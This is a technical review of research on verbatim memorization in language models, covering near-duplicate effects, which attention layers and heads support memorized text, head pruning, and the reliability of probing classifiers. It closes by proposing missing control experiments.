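Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, measured how much near-copies contribute. They generated 100 artificial sequences of 100 tokens each and inserted ten versions of each into a book. In most versions, they replaced some of the tokens with other plausible ones. They trained CroissantLLM further on these books and tested whether they could detect the original sequence:

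| Versions in the book | AUC for the original |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| The original and nine versions with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| The original only | 0.59 |

After additional training, nine copies of a passage with a few changes made it almost as detectable as nine exact copies did. This result is not about exact reproduction after normal training, but it shows that counting only exact copies can badly underestimate how much a model has learned about a passage.

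Near-copies are also common. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30 percent of sequences with exact duplicates in the Pile had at least one near-copy with no more than four tokens replaced. Ten percent of these sequences had as many near-copies as exact copies. The share with near-copies may be lower in the deduplicated Pile.

According to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), a summary of later work on the same question, a near-copy with 10 percent of its text changed has 60 to 80 percent of the effect of an exact copy. At that rate, the passage from Luke, which has four exact copies, would need three or four near-copies to reach the equivalent of six exact copies and belong in Recite. A Bible passage very likely has that many near-copies in other translations and quotations.

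Prashanth and colleagues' search for hidden copies suggests the opposite, but their measures of similar meaning and spelling may not identify passages that share nearly all their tokens. Near-copies can also interfere with one another. For example, five translations of a verse may help the model learn the verse but make any one translation harder to reproduce exactly.

Counting near-copies would also change how to read the CNN results. Suppose 30 percent of the texts in Recollect have so many near-copies that the model treats them like common texts. Even a classifier that perfectly recognized the model's exposure to each text would then find only 70 percent of the category, close to the 66.7 percent that the CNNs found. Recollect's low score could therefore mean either that few-shot memorization doesn't exist or that the category mixes real few-shot memories with texts that only look rare.

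## Which attention layers and heads does memorized text depend on?

In Pythia 12B, the CNNs recognize Guess texts mainly from attention in the lower layers and Recall texts mainly from attention in the last ones. Dentan and colleagues found this by mapping the attention weights that raise the CNNs' score for the correct category. The average value of these maps peaks at layer 6 of 36 for Guess, at layer 36 for Recall, and in the middle layers for unmemorized text. The Guess map for layer 6 has slanting lines in its left half, where tokens attend to the prefix, and the maps for layers 7 to 9 look similar. In the Recall maps for layers 31 to 36, the high values lie just below the main diagonal, where each token attends to the few tokens before it.

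They think the slanting lines come from copying. Regular syntax and repetition create simple links between prefix and suffix, which the model can form in its earliest layers. For Recall, they build on Huang and colleagues' finding that the prefix determines only some of the suffix tokens. They think the last layers predict the rest from the nearest words. In the passage from Luke, for example, the prefix might determine "narrow", and the last layers might then supply "door" from "through the narrow".

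The left half of a map also contains links between two prefix tokens, so some of the slanting lines may come from repetition within the prefix. The maps show where the categories differ, which may not be where the model produces the memorized text. To find out which layers and heads a memorized text depends on, researchers have to change them and check whether the model still reproduces the text.

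### A low-layer head that attends to rare words

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 paragraphs from the Pile, and it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 of them. They compared these with 12,422 paragraphs for which the model got at most ten tokens right before its first mistake.

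The first analysis used gradients, which measure how sensitive the loss is to each parameter. The memorized paragraphs had smaller gradients overall, because the model already predicted them well, but their gradients were more concentrated in the lower layers. Across partly memorized paragraphs, the pattern shifted smoothly between those of the non-memorized and memorized groups.

To find parameters that matter specifically for memorized text, they computed gradients for the objective

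−L(memorized text) + D(unmemorized text)

where L is the loss and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after a change. Minimizing this expression makes memorized text less likely while leaving predictions for other text alone. One part of the model stood out: the matrix that produces the value vectors of head 2 in layer 1. Both numbers start from zero, so this is the third head in the second layer.

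The head attends mostly to rare words. For each paragraph, Stoehr and colleagues ranked the prefix tokens by frequency in the corpus and measured how much attention each received when the model generated the first new token. The correlation between frequency rank and this head's attention was −0.97. In a sign-up notice for a newsletter, the head attended to "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email". Replacing "email" with a random token reduced the number of correct tokens before the first mistake by 45, even though "email" was about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may identify a paragraph by its rare words and use them to look up the continuation.

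They also tried to make the model forget the memorized text. Ten training steps that adjusted only the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest gradients removed more of it than adjusting all the weights did, and changed other text less. Adjusting a random 0.1 percent did not work. However, they do not report switching off only the head that attends to rare words, so the evidence for its role is indirect.

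### Bypassing attention one layer at a time

A more direct experiment suggests that memorized text depends on attention in the last layers. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, tested two GPT-Neo models and four Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters. For each family, they collected 15,000 texts, and every model in the family could reproduce more than 90 percent of them exactly. They then bypassed the attention in one layer by making every token attend only to itself. In the toy text "the door the door", the weights for the second "the" would change from 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47 to 0, 0 and 1. The token keeps its own value vector but receives nothing from earlier tokens. They argue that setting the whole attention output to zero would disturb the later layers more and make the model produce gibberish.

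The effect depended on the layer:

- Bypassing an early layer stopped almost all memorized text, but the model's benchmark scores also fell to chance level.
- Bypassing a layer in the last quarter reduced memorization considerably, with little effect on the benchmarks. The model still wrote coherent text.
- Bypassing every layer in any one quarter of the model brought exact reproduction close to zero. The benchmarks suffered least when this was the last quarter.

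The larger models lost less of their memorized text when one layer was missing.

Menta and colleagues explain the difference between early and late layers with a bound on how far the bypass can move the last token's vector:

‖v′ − v‖ ≤ (1 + ‖W‖) × M × (1 − α) + ε

Here v is the vector after the layer with normal attention, and v′ is the vector after the bypass. W is a matrix that approximates the MLP layer, and ε accounts for the error in this approximation. M is the largest distance between the last token's vector and any earlier token's vector, and α is the last token's attention weight on itself. If α is close to 1, the bypass changes little because the last token already attends almost only to itself.

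The next layer multiplies the upper limit on this change by (1 + ‖W‖)(1 + α), where ‖W‖ and α are that layer's values. If ‖W‖ = 1 and α = 0.5, the limit triples. A change in an early layer passes through more layers than a change in a late one, so its limit can grow much larger. But a larger limit doesn't mean the actual change is larger. The proof also assumes that the MLP layer runs after attention, while Pythia runs the two in parallel.

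The finding about late layers may have a simpler explanation, which is that small disturbances affect exact reproduction much more than benchmark scores. Suppose bypassing a late layer changes the top-ranked token at 3 percent of steps, independently at each step. The chance of getting 32 tokens right would be 0.97³², or about 38 percent, so the model would lose about 62 percent of its memorized texts. Its score on a multiple-choice test might hardly change, because it only has to rate the right answer above the wrong ones. To rule this out, Menta and colleagues would need to disturb the model equally strongly in a way unrelated to late attention.

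They also suggest that some layers contribute almost exclusively to memorization, because bypassing them barely lowered scores on two reasoning tests, PIQA and ARC-Easy. But scores fell more on HellaSwag and LAMBADA, which test how well a model continues ordinary text. Late attention therefore seems to help predict the next words in general, and a model can reproduce memorized text only if it gets every one of those predictions right.

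### Starting and continuing a memorized passage

To reproduce a passage, a model must start it and then continue it. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* tests whether starting and continuing depend on the same parts of GPT-Neo 125M. The model has about 32,500 connections between heads and MLP layers, and a circuit is a small set of these connections that accounts for a particular behavior.

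The researchers found 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model reproduced exactly. They shortened each prefix until the model left the original text, which identified the point where one token decides whether it recites the passage. They then built two sets of paired texts:

| | Text | Model's next word | Partner text | Model's next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Biography of a South Korean fencer, cut just before the memorized wording | "who" | Biography of a South Korean sprinter | A full stop, as in the memorized text about the fencer |
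| Continuing | "… is a Pakistani field" | "hockey" | "… is a Pakistani politician" | "who" |

The researchers measured a connection's effect by running the model on both texts of a pair and replacing the signal on that connection with the one from the partner text. They used gradients to estimate which connections had the largest effects, then looked for the smallest circuit that accounted for at least 85 percent of the difference between the paired texts. The smallest circuit for starting had 141 connections, or 0.43 percent of the model, while the one for continuing had only 14.

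The starting circuit also controlled continuation. On the continuation pairs, the model chose the memorized token 97 percent of the time. Replacing all the model's signals with those from the partner texts lowered this to 12.7 percent, and replacing only those on the starting circuit's 141 connections lowered it to 12.9 percent. The continuation circuit, which has 14 connections, accounted for only 41 percent of the difference between the starting pairs.

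The starting circuit also worked on other kinds of text. The share of memorized tokens fell from 77.6 to 9.3 percent on program code and from 90.5 to 5.2 percent on web pages. Making the model return to a memorized passage was much harder. On web pages, the highest reported share after restoring the signals was 23.8 percent. The researchers suggest that a small trigger controls whether the model recites, while the text is spread more widely through the model.

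The continuation result is weaker evidence than it looks from the numbers. Many models would continue "Pakistani field" with "hockey" without having memorized the article. The paired texts also differ only in their last token, so a circuit that just passes on that token could do well. Both circuits failed as explanations when the researchers replaced signals with zeros or averages instead of signals from the partner text. The researchers partly expected this, because such replacements can produce signals unlike any the model normally processes.

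### Removing more than half of the heads

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed heads that a model doesn't need for ordinary text and checked how much memorized text went with them. They attached a switch to each head and left the model's own parameters unchanged. A training procedure then set the switches by minimizing

max(0, L(switched) − L(original) − log r) + λ Σ σ(a)

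L(switched) and L(original) are the losses on a benchmark with and without the switches. r limits how much the perplexity may rise, and it was set to 1, so any increase added a penalty. Each head has a learned number a, which σ converts to a value between 0 and 1. The head is off if this value is 0.5 or less. The last term rewards switching heads off, and λ = 0.0001 sets the strength of that reward.

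They used OpenAI's GPT-2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile. As a control, they removed the same number of heads at random and averaged the results of five draws. Perplexity is measured on WikiText, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Heads removed | Choice of heads | Texts still 32-extractable | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
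|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | Learned | 473 of 5,540 | 10.08 | 9.16 |
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | Random | 330 of 5,540 | 10.08 | 146.82 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | Learned | 2,875 of 20,000 | 7.56 | 7.32 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | Random | 4,326 of 20,000 | 7.56 | 18.30 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | Learned | 3,500 of 20,000 | 6.90 | 6.73 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | Random | 4,751 of 20,000 | 6.90 | 17.20 |

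Removing 729 heads from GPT-2-XL reduced the number of memorized texts by 91.5 percent and made the model slightly better at predicting Wikipedia articles. The reduction was 94 percent for 16-token suffixes and 77 percent for 50-token suffixes, each with a prefix of the same length.

The random control shows that memorized text disappears whichever heads are removed. The main difference with the learned selection is that the model can still predict Wikipedia text. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro selected heads using LAMBADA instead, they removed fewer heads, and different ones, but most memorized texts still disappeared. In GPT-2-XL, for example, removing 558 heads left 1,133 of the 5,540 memorized texts. They conclude that memorization is spread across many heads.

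One of the controls probably contains a mistake. For GPT-2-XL, the reported counts after randomly removing 729 heads are identical to those after randomly removing 558, at all three text lengths. Averages over different random draws would almost never match exactly.

The improved perplexity also doesn't show that the rest of the model is unharmed. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose the heads using one part of WikiText and measured perplexity on another part, so the procedure could have adapted the model to Wikipedia's style. They report results for each pruned model only on the benchmark they used to choose its heads. Removing heads that help only with program code or legal boilerplate wouldn't raise perplexity on WikiText, so the procedure could have removed them. The Pythia list contains a lot of code and boilerplate, and some of the drop may have occurred because the model became worse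 at writing them. Comparing its predictions for unmemorized code before and after pruning would help show whether it did.

### Concentrated attention and agreement between heads

To explain why pruning works, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro looked at how sharply heads focus. They call a row of an attention map saturated if one of its weights is above 0.95. The head's output is then almost exactly the value vector of one token, and theoretical work on simplified transformers suggests that this lets heads retrieve specific tokens. They also measured the margin between the model's two most probable next tokens, which is the difference between their scores before the softmax. A margin of m means the first token is eᵐ times as probable as the second.

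| | Pythia 2.8B, before | Pythia 2.8B, after | GPT-2-XL, before | GPT-2-XL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated rows, memorized text relative to unmemorized | 1.40 | 1.22 | 1.76 | 1.32 |
| Margin on memorized text | 8.79 | 3.60 | 7.68 | 3.86 |
| Margin on unmemorized text | 2.01 | 1.86 | 2.02 | 1.76 |

In the complete Pythia model, a margin of 8.79 makes the top-ranked token about 6,600 times as probable as the second. After pruning, it is typically about 37 times as probable. The right token still usually ranks first, but small disturbances can now change the ranking and break the exact match.

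On memorized text, more of the saturated heads also gave their highest weight to the same token. This difference narrowed after pruning, but Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro note that this could be simply because there were fewer saturated heads to compare.

The heads that remained also spread their attention more widely, although the training procedure was not designed to cause this. This is possibly because removing a head changes the vectors that later layers receive, so those layers can no longer focus their attention as narrowly. If so, removing a head might affect memorized text mainly through its effect on other heads.

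These measurements are correlations, so they don't show that saturation causes memorization. Memorized texts are also easier to predict than the unmemorized texts in the comparison. A model would probably be confident about an easy counting sequence it had never seen, and a head that copies from earlier in the prompt could also produce saturated rows. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro list a comparison with equally predictable unmemorized text as future work.

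### Attention finds the text, MLP layers store it

In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) propose that attention heads pass on information about which sequence the model is processing, and MLP layers store what comes next.

The test used random sequences of 100 ones and zeros, which a model can't guess. The training set contained 100,000 such sequences, some appearing far more often than others. About 17 bits are usually enough to identify one, because 2¹⁷ is roughly 131,000. Once the attention heads pass on those bits in a usable form, the MLP layers can in principle supply the rest of the sequence.

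Most of their evidence comes from models with a single attention layer followed by a small MLP network:

1. **Swapping parts.** They trained a model on one set of sequences and then on a second set, which made it forget the first. Then they combined the attention weights from the end of training with the MLP weights saved before the switch. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the first set better than chance, so the older MLP weights still held some of what the model had forgotten.
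2. **Identifying sequences.** They showed the model 1,000 new sequences and trained simple classifiers to identify each one from the model's internal vectors. With vectors from the attention layer, accuracy was above 80 percent early in training and kept rising. With vectors from the MLP network, it stayed well below 50 percent and later declined.
3. **Freezing attention.** They copied the model at many points in training, froze the attention weights and trained only the MLP network on new sequences. The copies learned these sequences better when the classifiers could identify sequences more accurately from their attention vectors.

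The attention maps of these models have vertical bars because each head reads from a fixed set of positions and passes on much the same information at every point in the sequence. The MLP can therefore use the same rule to recognize a sequence at every position.

This also makes later memorization faster. After the switch, the models needed fewer exposures to learn new sequences than at the start, and the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some after a single exposure. A transformer can therefore memorize from one exposure, at least if its earlier training consisted entirely of memorizing similar sequences. A sequence counted as memorized if the model predicted 90 percent of its bits correctly when given the true preceding bits, a looser standard than exact reproduction.

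If language models work this way, switching off heads might stop a model from retrieving a text without erasing it. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro similarly warn that their own method leaves the remaining weights unchanged, and that longer prompts or repeated sampling might still recover the text. The proposal also fits two earlier results. Huang and colleagues found that Pythia could memorize new passages with its attention heads kept fixed, and Eichin and colleagues found the strongest signs of memorization in MLP layers.

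However, random bits have no grammar, repetition or shared phrases, and a model with one attention layer can't show how work is divided between low and high layers. In real text, attention has to do much more than identify a sequence. The slanting lines for Guess link repeated words, and the short links for Recall connect neighboring words. Neither pattern looks much like that of a head that reads from fixed positions.

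### Do Guess and Recall explain the conflicting results?

Stoehr and colleagues found signs of memorization in low layers, while Menta and colleagues could reduce memorization with few side effects only in high layers. Dentan and colleagues argue that the two groups were mostly studying different kinds of text. They found that code snippets made up 54 percent of Stoehr and colleagues' data, and they think the low-layer head in that study reflects the regular syntax of code, as in the Guess category. They also think that bypassing late layers, as Menta and colleagues did, interferes with the gap-filling needed for the Recall category.

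The layers fit this explanation well, since layer 6 of 36 in Pythia 12B and the second of 12 layers in GPT-Neo 125M are both one sixth of the way through the model. Menta and colleagues also drew their Pythia texts from the same list as Prashanth and colleagues. Few texts on that list follow a template, so most of Menta and colleagues' sample may well belong to Recall.

But the low-layer head attends to rare words, which isn't how a head that copies regular syntax behaves. The Guess maps instead have lines between matching words. The newsletter notice that illustrates the head is ordinary prose. Its two halves share almost no words except ones such as "to" and "the", and its ROUGE-L score is about 0.1, so the overlap rule would put it in Recall. Stoehr and colleagues had also discarded every paragraph in which fewer than half the tokens were unique, which removed some of the most repetitive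 texts. Code also isn't the same as Guess, since some code has little repetition and 46 percent of the samples weren't code.

Eichin and colleagues' experiment fits the explanation less well. Their sample excluded code and repeating passages, so most of its texts should belong to Recall. But in a small Pythia model, nearly all of them depended on one head in the lowest layer, which also matters for other text. At least in small models, Recall texts seem to need low-layer attention too.

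Bypassing the whole last quarter of a model raises a similar problem. If Guess texts depended only on lower layers, the rate of exact reproduction should have fallen only to about their share of the sample, but Menta and colleagues report that it fell almost to zero. This result isn't decisive, because a rate close to zero could still include a small group of Guess texts. Bypassing a quarter of the layers could also disturb the model enough to break nearly any exact match.

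None of these researchers switched off heads or layers and then counted Guess and Recall texts separately. Dentan and colleagues call their localization indirect and suggest this experiment as future work. For now, the two categories plausibly explain part of the conflict, but the results fit about as well with a single process in which low layers identify the passage and late layers determine the exact next word, so that damage to either can stop the model from reproducing any given memorized text.

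### How reliable are the methods for locating memories?

Different methods can identify different parts of the same model as important for memorized text. Using gradients, Stoehr and colleagues singled out head 2 in layer 1, but other components mattered more when they transferred internal signals between original and altered paragraphs. They cite a 2023 study in which Chang, Thomason and Jia examined whether methods for locating memorized text agree. The methods include setting weights to zero, learning which weights to remove, and ranking weights by their gradients.

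Hase and colleagues questioned in 2023 whether locating a memory helps with changing it, and Stoehr and colleagues tried to answer this by adjusting only the weights they had located. Their success shows that these weights are an efficient place to intervene, but it is weaker evidence about where the model stores the text. Adam, the optimizer they used, initially moves every weight by about the same distance, whatever the size of its gradient, so the loss changes by roughly that distance times the sum of the gradients' sizes. If the selected weights have gradients 100 times as large as typical ones, adjusting them changes the loss about 100 times as much as adjusting the same number of random weights. Adjusting the random weights would then fail even if the text were stored mostly outside the selected weights.

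*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* cites a 2024 finding by Miller and colleagues that scores for how well a circuit explains a behavior depend heavily on how researchers disable the rest of the model. Researchers choose which components to replace, at which tokens, and whether to use zeros, averages or signals from another text. The memorization circuits, for example, accounted for nearly the whole difference with one kind of replacement and very little with the others.

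## Does a good fit show that the mechanisms are separate?

Dentan and colleagues conclude that Guess and Recall involve different mechanisms because CNNs can tell their attention maps apart. The argument has three steps:

1. The CNNs classify most texts correctly, so the attention maps of the categories differ.
2. The maps differ because the model produces the suffixes in different ways, and not only because the texts are different.
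3. These different ways of producing a suffix are separate mechanisms.

The benchmark supports the first step well. The second is less secure because, although the suffix must depend on causal links to the prefix, the CNNs may rely on other features of the maps. The third doesn't necessarily follow, because one mechanism can produce different maps for different inputs. An induction head, for example, produces a slanting line only when the text repeats itself.

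### Repetition produces slanting lines without memorization

The overlap rule for Guess depends on templates and repeated wording. Attention heads also link repeated words, whether or not the model has memorized the text. The toy head that processed "the door the door" produced the start of a slanting line without any training. A CNN could therefore match attention maps to the Guess category without detecting anything about memorization.

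In defense of the argument, the slanting line may itself be the mechanism. If the model continues a repetitive text by copying from the prefix, then sorting texts by repetition also sorts them by how the model produces them. But the same line can appear when copying isn't enough to produce the text. The invented staff directory would be classed as Guess, and its repeated layout would make it look like Guess, even though the model had memorized the names and numbers.

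Repetition can't explain the whole score, however. If a CNN recognized every Guess text by its repetition and divided the remaining texts at random, Recall and Non-memorized would each have an F1 score of only 50 percent. The counts that Dentan and colleagues publish allow a direct comparison:

| Correct category | Predicted Non-memorized | Predicted Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Non-memorized | 129,314 | 6,079 |
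| Recall | 6,125 | 127,876 |

When the CNNs did not assign a text to Guess, they chose correctly between these two categories more than 95 percent of the time. Dentan and colleagues don't single out this comparison, but it is better evidence of a difference related to memory than the scheme's minimum F1 of 89.0 percent.

The CNNs also classified Non-memorized texts as Guess in 8,607 predictions. Counting how many of those texts meet the overlap rule would take no new training. If nearly all of them do, the CNNs probably recognize Guess by repetition, regardless of whether the model can complete the text.

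### Memorized and unmemorized texts have different content

The CNNs could separate Recall from Non-memorized by the kind of text. Software licenses, for example, often have line breaks at a fixed width. The CNNs could identify a license from the evenly spaced vertical bars that result, but those bars would not show how the model reproduces it.

Memorized texts are also easier for the model to predict, and heads concentrate their attention more when processing them. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured the entropy of attention, which is higher when a head spreads its attention more widely. Entropy was lower on memorized text, by an average of 0.13 per head in Pythia 2.8B and 0.02 in GPT-2-XL. If any easily predicted text concentrates attention, a CNN could use that concentration to recognize Recall.

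Genre alone probably doesn't explain why the CNNs separated Recall from Non-memorized so well. They were fairly poor at separating source code from other memorized text, even though code looks very different from prose. Differences in layout and predictability are harder to rule out as explanations.

### What studies of probes have found

A probe is a classifier trained on a model's internal values. Belinkov (2021) reviewed the method in *Probing Classifiers*, including probes that use attention weights. His main concern is that a probe can show that those values contain information about a property, but not that the model uses this information.

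The experiments he reviews give mixed evidence on whether models use the information that probes find. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a property was the same in every example and so couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the models' internal values. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's representations, and found that removing a property that probes predicted well did not necessarily reduce performance much. But Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a model's internal values, and the model became better at matching verbs to their subjects in examples designed to test this. Probes can therefore find information that a model uses, but confirming that the model uses it requires an intervention.

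A probe may also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might count as an adverb wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. The accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task is called selectivity. On ELMo, an earlier language model, the results were:

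| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer could have got most of its accuracy by memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang also replaced ELMo's trained layers with an untrained network that used the same word vectors. The linear probe was still 96.3 percent accurate on this network, so high accuracy was weak evidence of what the trained layers had learned.

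Ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the order. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 vs. 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). The memorization benchmark ranks schemes only by how well the CNNs classify them. Guess and Recall lead the plain Reconstruct scheme by just 1.3 points, so a similar correction could change their order.

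Flexible probes can combine features that the model keeps separate. Hewitt and Liang's hidden-layer probe often labeled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. They suspect that it picked up signs of a plural and signs of a name separately, then combined them. A CNN could similarly learn that evenly spaced vertical bars without slanting lines indicate Recall, even if no single process in the model corresponds to that combination.

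### Can random labels work for whole texts?

Control tasks suit words because the same word occurs in both the training and the test data. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences. If every text occurs only once, a probe can't learn anything from random labels that would help on the test data.

Memorized texts are unusual because many of them recur. The Pythia list contains the first 64 tokens of 2,048-token training sequences. Suppose that a license notice of 300 tokens has 20,000 copies. A run of 64 tokens fits into the notice at 237 positions, so about 2,300 sequences (20,000 × 237 / 2,048) should begin with a run from it. If the model memorized all of these openings, a random draw of 6,000 from about 1.57 million Recite texts would include about nine of them, with roughly six in the CNNs' training set and three in their test set. Dentan and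 colleagues describe a random draw and mention no step to keep copies of a passage in the same set, so the CNNs may have learned to recognize particular notices.

Researchers could therefore run a version of the control task. They would group near-identical passages into families, give each family a random label, train a CNN on some members of each family, and test how well it predicts the labels of the rest. A high score would mean that recognizing boilerplate could account for part of the fit.

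Pimentel and colleagues argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the random labels in control tasks don't resemble natural language, because a word such as "love" can be both a noun and a verb but gets only one label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a model's representations can't help with a random task. In its experiments, a probe that had seemed selective in other tests reached 74.48 percent accuracy on random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones.

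Researchers still use the method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to part-of-speech tagging, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for judging probes.

A more recent variant would suit memorization better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from earlier in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by working out a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one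 model and 0.263 for another. (AUROC is the same measure as the AUC used to test for planted texts.) For memorization, researchers could group texts by repetition instead of position, then test whether CNNs can distinguish memorized from unmemorized texts within each group.

### Does attention explain the model's output?

Researchers have also long disputed whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of which inputs mattered, and that very different attention weights could lead to equivalent predictions.

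The toy head shows how this is possible. At the second "the", its attention weights are 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. If both occurrences of "the" have the same value vector, the weights 0, 0.06 and 0.94 give exactly the same output. The cell on the slanting line is now 0, so a CNN would receive a different map for the same output. In a real model, earlier layers usually make the two value vectors differ, but they may still be similar enough for much of the weight to move without changing the prediction.

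Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had treated attention scores as independent of the parameters that compute them. A trained model's attention weights can't vary freely, so the existence of alternative weights doesn't make the actual ones meaningless. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes later work that found attention more useful for some tasks than others, and one study that presents it as suitable for describing a transformer's overall behavior because it follows syntactic structure.

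In their memorization study, Dentan and colleagues use attention in this broader way. They look for patterns across thousands of texts in an intact model, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply supports treating those patterns as informative. But the CNNs don't receive the value vectors, which determine what a head passes on.

### What a low score can miss

The CNNs also don't receive the MLP layers or the identity of individual heads. If two kinds of text used different heads in the same layer to make the same links, their pooled maps would be identical. Pooling can hide a difference between categories but can't create one, because different pooled maps must come from different original maps. Pooling therefore weakens the case against Recollect, but not the finding that the maps for Guess and Recall differ. A CNN trained on the 40 separate heads of one layer could test whether pooling hides anything,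 and it would need about as many input channels as the current 36.

Dentan and colleagues deliberately trained briefly on little data, which has a similar effect. Hewitt and Liang's results lend this choice some support, since small training sets and weight decay could make their probes more selective. Dropout, which the CNNs also use, helped little. But smaller training sets greatly reduced accuracy when probes had to identify which word another word depended on, so a real pattern can be too complex to learn from a few examples.

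Pythia 12B has memorized enough texts in every category to train the CNNs on ten times as many. If the score for Recollect then rose well above 65 percent, the original test used too few texts to detect the difference. If it levelled off, the case that attention contains no clearer distinction would be stronger.

As an alternative to choosing one training size, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the model's internal values. Without the attention maps, 12,000 labels from three equally common categories would take log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits each, or about 19,000 bits in total. With the maps, they would take far fewer bits if the categories were easy to learn, and somewhat fewer if the distinction were real but difficult to learn.

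### Do the other findings support separate mechanisms?

The best evidence for consistency is that Guess and Recall came first for all three Pythia sizes. This agreement makes a chance result less likely, but it does not show what the CNNs detect. We would expect the same result if the CNNs mostly respond to repetition, because repetitive texts produce slanting lines in every model.

The locations are more informative, because repetition could explain why evidence for Guess is strongest in the lower layers but not why evidence for Recall is strongest in the last ones. Menta and colleagues' results fit this pattern, but Dentan and colleagues acknowledge that their localization is indirect and still needs ablations for each category.

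### Four missing controls

The paper and its supplement report none of the four controls described here. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro proposed one of them, a comparison with equally predictable text, but did not run it. The designs and predictions that follow are this report's analysis, not published proposals.

Researchers could train the same small CNN on information from the text alone instead of on attention maps. For each sample, they would make a 64-by-64 grid with a 1 wherever two tokens are identical and a 0 everywhere else. A second grid could mark line breaks. The CNN should recognize Guess easily under any theory, because the overlap rule depends only on the text, so the useful result is how well it separates Recall from Non-memorized. The CNN has to be small because the model computes its attention maps from the text, so a powerful classifier could in principle learn anything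 the maps contain.

Researchers could run Pythia on texts it never trained on, such as staff directories and license notices written after the Pile's cutoff date, and classify the attention maps with the existing CNNs. A directory with a familiar layout but unpredictable names would be a better test than a new counting list, because the model could guess how the list continues but could neither guess nor recall the directory's suffix.

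A stronger test would compare attention maps of the same passage before and after the model memorizes it, using planted texts like those of Huang and colleagues. The wording would stay the same, so any change in the classification must come from the model. Their finding that Pythia can memorize text with its attention heads fixed suggests a third possible outcome, in which the model learns the passage but the maps barely change.

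Shuffling all the labels should reduce the F1 score to about 33 percent whichever explanation is right, so this test mainly checks for mistakes in the set-up. Giving each family of near-identical passages a single random label would measure how much the CNNs gain from recognizing boilerplate. The main experiment should then keep each family entirely in either the training or the test set.

Each Recall text would need to be compared with an unmemorized text that has similar perplexity, repetition, line breaks and subject matter. Near misses, where the model gets 31 of 32 suffix tokens right, are easy to match but may involve the same process as exact reproduction. Unseen texts with equally low perplexity would avoid this problem, though there may be few of them.

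| Control | If the CNNs respond to the kind of text | If they respond to how the model produces the suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only classifier, Recall or Non-memorized | Close to the 95 percent achieved with attention | Much closer to 50 percent |
| New directories with unpredictable names | Mostly Guess | Mostly Non-memorized |
| Same passage before and after memorization | Classification stays the same | Changes from Non-memorized to Recall |
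| Random labels for families of passages | Well above chance if recognizing boilerplate matters | Close to chance |
| Equally predictable unseen texts | CNNs confuse them with Recall | CNNs still separate them from Recall |

Most of these tests would take little compute. Dentan and colleagues report using 2,190 GPU-hours in total for their experiments, which covered 54 schemes and 27 ROUGE settings. If that time was spread evenly, one run across all three model sizes took about 27 GPU-hours. Planting thousands of passages in a large model would take considerably more compute, but the text-only classifier would not need to run a language model.
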